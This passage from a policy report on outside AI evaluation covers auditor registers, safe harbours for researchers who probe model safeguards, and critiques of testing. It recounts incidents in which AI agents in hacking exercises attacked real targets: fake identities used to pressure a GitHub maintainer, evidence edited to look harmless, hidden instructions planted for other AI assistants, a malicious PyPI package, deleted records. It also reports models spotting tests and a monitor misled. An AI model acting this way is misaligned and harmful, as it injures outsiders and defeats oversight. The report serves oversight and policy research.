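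California has taken a first step. On the day he signed SB 813, Newsom also signed AB 1405, which requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need in order to comply with state law.

A register mostly shows who is doing the work, not how well they do it. The Business Software Alliance complained that SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have a minimum amount of experience, accreditation from a recognised body or independently tested methods. The state agency could add some of these requirements when it writes its criteria. But if it required a long record of similar work, hardly anyone would qualify, because the field is so new.

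Repeating some of the evaluators' work would be more useful. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the repeat measurements that helped in Gujarat. But the department could use this power as rarely as it liked, so IVOs might not expect to be checked. They would find it harder to ignore random checks on a fixed share of their work.

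The bill would also have GAO, Congress's audit office, report each year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are from the AI industry. The government would still need expertise, since officials can't supervise evaluators whose work they don't understand. Leicht concedes this but thinks overseeing evaluators is somewhat easier than overseeing the training of frontier models.

### Researchers who test without permission

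A licensing law would do little for researchers who test public models without an invitation. Many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, even by someone who wants to report the weakness. A researcher who does it anyway could lose their account or face a lawsuit.

A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow reasonable rules. Many software companies already make such promises to people who look for security flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to do the same. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading AI developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection.

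Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* suggests that a company promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless it has evidence that the researcher broke its testing rules. It also proposes a central office to receive flaw reports and pass them on, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. The office would give companies time to fix a dangerous flaw before telling the public.

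Companies might worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. Clear rules would help, for example by forbidding researchers from taking other people's data or using a flaw to cause harm. A company could still take action against anyone who broke the rules.

The recent American measures don't protect uninvited researchers from lawsuits. SB 813 has no safe harbour for them, and the FRONTIER Act's protection covers only licensed IVOs. The bill would let any member of the public report a serious safety incident to the government in confidence, but a researcher might still have to break a company's terms to discover one. Legislators could add a safe harbour without waiting for an IVO market to develop. This would allow far more people to test the models that the public uses, though it wouldn't give them access to company records.

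## Could relying on outside evaluators make matters worse?

Even a strict law on outside evaluation wouldn't satisfy every critic. Some people want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and think evaluators help the companies such a ban would stop.

### Do evaluators make dangerous companies look responsible?

These critics argue that an evaluation can prevent a catastrophe only if someone has to act on a bad result. When Apollo Research explained how its work would reduce risk, it assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and would require action when an evaluation found something worrying. The critics reply that no such regulations exist, and that people who fear extinction should be campaigning for them. They say that identifying dangerous models achieves little until a government forbids such models.

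They also object that outside evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. Leading AI researchers warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The critics therefore think a company should have to show that its research won't kill everyone before continuing it. Under outside evaluation, the company is already free to continue, and the evaluator looks for evidence that a particular model is dangerous. If the evaluator finds nothing or runs out of time, the company carries on.

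Evaluation also competes with campaigning for money and people. According to the critics, it's a comfortable career for someone who fears extinction but would rather not say so in public, because evaluators' reports rarely use the word. A developer can also cite its work with a respected evaluator as a sign that it's behaving well. The critics don't expect evaluators to call for a halt, given their ties to the industry and their need for access.

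Someone sympathetic to this view adds that even accurate reassurance can do damage. A politician who hears that today's models can't cause a particular catastrophe may stop paying attention, and later wish someone had pressed harder. But an evaluator who published only alarming results would soon lose the trust that makes those results useful.

Defenders of evaluation reply that a legislature can restrict dangerous models more easily if someone already knows how to identify them. They compare AI with medicines. In 1962, the US Congress required drug companies to prove that a product was effective as well as safe before selling it. Congress acted after a public outcry over a disaster, but it could build on earlier, weaker rules and an existing agency. The defenders add that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants a new restriction, because a company may generally do what the law doesn't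 forbid. Evaluators supply some of the evidence needed to persuade legislators.

The defenders also say the critics are wrong about the law. The European Union, California and New York have all passed rules for developers of advanced AI. But the critics are right about the results so far, since no published finding by a third-party evaluator seems to have stopped a release. The American government did force Claude Fable 5 off the market after Amazon's report, which shows that officials can act on outside evidence when they want to. The critics therefore have a good case for binding rules, but a weaker one for closing down the evaluators.

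It's harder to say whether evaluation draws effort away from binding limits. In September 2026, six companies promised outside audits and the White House stuck to self-regulation, as the critics would expect. But METR's president testified to senators the next day, and METR's November report on Anthropic led some people to call for new laws. If evaluators closed, their staff might not become campaigners either. METR mostly competes with AI companies for researchers, so many of its people would probably join a developer.

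The objection would be stronger if companies or legislators regularly cited evaluations as a reason to reject binding limits, and weaker if new laws relied on evaluators' methods and regulators used the findings to stop something. An evaluator can make its name harder to misuse by stating in each report that the result isn't an approval, and by objecting publicly when a company presents it as one.

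### False confidence

An evaluator who fails to get a model to do something dangerous has shown only that those attempts didn't work. According to Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), a clean result means that a model is safe only if the evaluators thought of the serious ways it could cause harm, chose test tasks that are good substitutes for the real ones, and got the model to show its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions, and that regulation based on evaluations should halt development when developers can't justify them.

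Evaluators accept much of this. Apollo Research has said that evaluations alone aren't enough, and AISI considers the science too young to certify any system as safe. But a minister or customer may remember a good result without these caveats.

Safety testing can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for, as Anthropic's own testing did in 2026. Its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises, and Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Outside evaluators can miss dangers in the same way, because they also have to think of a situation before they can test it.

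Some behaviour takes longer to appear than a test lasts. Before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model behaved as intended. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary, but that control should depend more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and handling incidents well.

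The choice of test can also change the result a great deal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic ran its own simulated challenge, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, and counted severely harmful actions.

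| Model | AISI's 100 challenges | Anthropic's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |

The tests measured somewhat different things, so the figures don't contradict each other. But a reader who saw only AISI's figures might think Anthropic had almost solved the problem. Even within AISI's study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 challenges but often attacked when researchers had it resume a replay of a real incident.

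The newer Claude models did better, but Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test. The newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this suspicion in only 2% of its runs.

The main reply is that without outside evaluators, people would have only the company's word, which could make them just as complacent. Evaluators' findings also aren't always reassuring. In its November report, METR said that Anthropic had understated how fast it was speeding up.

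A simple model shows when testing would do more harm than good. Suppose that evaluators detect a share *d* of dangerous models and that developers fix a share *f* of the ones detected. Suppose also that a clean report makes people careless, which multiplies the expected harm from each dangerous model the evaluators missed by *k*. Testing then makes matters worse if

*k > 1 + df/(1 − d)*.

If evaluators detect 60% of dangerous models and developers fix all of those, evaluation makes matters worse overall only if carelessness multiplies the harm from the undetected models by more than 2.5. If developers fix only a tenth of the detected models, any multiplier above 1.15 is enough. False confidence is therefore a much bigger problem when companies can ignore bad reports.

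Nobody has measured *k* for AI, but researchers could look for signs of it. They could check whether companies loosen their monitoring, or customers skip their own checks, after a favorable report. Evaluators could also review their old reports each year and list the dangers discovered since, which would help readers estimate how much the tests had missed.

### The British test that targeted a real software project

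In July 2026, AISI set AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find protected data on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, using seven models and two versions of the network. AISI wanted to know what a capable attacker could do, so it gave the agents access to the open internet and turned off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine out of 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved.

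In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. In another run, an agent publicly posted its GitHub login details so that other agents in the exercise could use the account.

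The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected that it was malicious and opened it only inside a secure, isolated system. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert, and no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

The agents had been doing this for about three days when AISI noticed. On 28 July, a general security alarm flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

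AISI had made several mistakes. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as having no permitted solution. The instructions didn't tell agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had thought this unnecessary for models with safety training. No system monitored the runs as they happened. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and was too slow to reconsider that decision. A week earlier, it had also reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, which gave it some warning that agents would look for unintended routes.

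The set-up doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes one agent reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the attack in a simulation. They added evidence to the agent's notes that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked every time, although when asked separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section with instructions not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

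AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed the tests. It could then resume most of its work.

Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then allowed them again in August under new conditions. Evaluators should normally run such tests in a sealed environment with no internet access. They should check beforehand that the exercise can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and stop any run that goes beyond those limits.

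*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The July incident may explain this, but so may a request from the Trump administration. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, and dropped the request in October.

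#### Tests that did cause damage

Other tests affected real systems more seriously. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, all during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

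Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. AISI's rate of nine in 43 was far higher, probably because AISI gave a very capable model internet access and a hard, sometimes faulty exercise.

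Stopping outside tests wouldn't remove the risk, because developers run similar tests themselves, and one of those led to the Hugging Face attack. AISI found its problem itself and told the public a week later, whereas OpenAI took a week just to learn of the break-in.

The behaviour could also appear outside a test. AISI stressed that its set-up didn't reflect how the public uses these models, but Anthropic has given some partners access to Mythos 5 without its hacking filters. AISI (2026) adds that people increasingly give models long tasks without supervising them. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated. If evaluators hadn't run these tests, a similar attack might have started in a customer's office, where nobody was looking for it.

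These are good reasons to keep testing, but safer tests may make false confidence more likely. Sealing off a test protects outsiders, but it also removes tools that a real attacker would have, and the model may detect that its surroundings are artificial. In AISI's 100 simulated challenges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It still attacked outsiders in 32% of runs, but nobody can be sure what it would do on a real network.

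The case against outside testing of the most dangerous abilities would be stronger if more incidents occurred under the new controls, and weaker if the controls worked and outsiders kept finding behaviour that developers had missed. The public needs to know how many tests evaluators run and how many exceed their permitted limits to judge this. AISI published both numbers for the July exercise, and other evaluators could do the same.

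### Would the burden protect the biggest companies?

Opponents of compulsory evaluation worry that it would entrench today's leading developers. Much of the work costs about the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose each developer's share of the bill is $2.3 million a year, as in the earlier invented example. That is less than 0.005% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 11.5% for a start-up earning $20 million. The start-up might give up, or sell itself to a larger rival.

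Large developers may also influence what everyone else has to do. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to work with leading developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards. A procedure that suits a company with thousands of employees may be impossible for one with twenty. AISI isn't seeking to make these practices compulsory, so a small company could ignore them for now, but customers and insurers might come to expect them.

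Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluations only for the very largest developers. For a company just above the act's threshold of $5 billion in revenue over three years, three years of the same evaluation costs would come to about 0.14% of that revenue.

An exemption is risky, though, because less prominent developers aren't far behind. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a dangerous ability first appeared at a large company, an exempt developer might have it within a year. One compromise would be to give every new model a cheap automated test and require a full examination only if the result was worrying or the company was very large.

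The burden could entrench large evaluators too. Anthropic's new safety conditions are sensible, but a university group may not have the staff to build a sealed test environment and monitor it live. AISI needed about two months to resume most of its testing, with several teams on the problem and help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. If only a few organisations can meet such conditions, developers will face fewer critics. Free software can help, and AISI has released parts of the system it uses to run evaluations, along with tools for isolating AI agents.

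Evaluation can also delay useful products. Suppose a new model would be worth $100 million a week to its users, and an outside test would delay it by two weeks. The delay would cost users $200 million. If the test has a 1% chance of preventing a $50 billion accident, it saves an average of $500 million and is worth the wait. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves an average of only $50 million, which is less than the delay costs. Many people who worry about AI would still accept the test, because they would count some delay as a benefit in itself.

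Good data on these burdens would help more than further argument. If a law set a size threshold, researchers could see whether companies stayed just below it to avoid the rules, and whether fewer start-ups grew past it than before. They could also record how long each release waited for an evaluator and what the evaluator found in that time. Long waits would support the objection if evaluators rarely found a serious fault. If most tests could be done while the developer ran its own checks, users would wait only slightly longer for each release.
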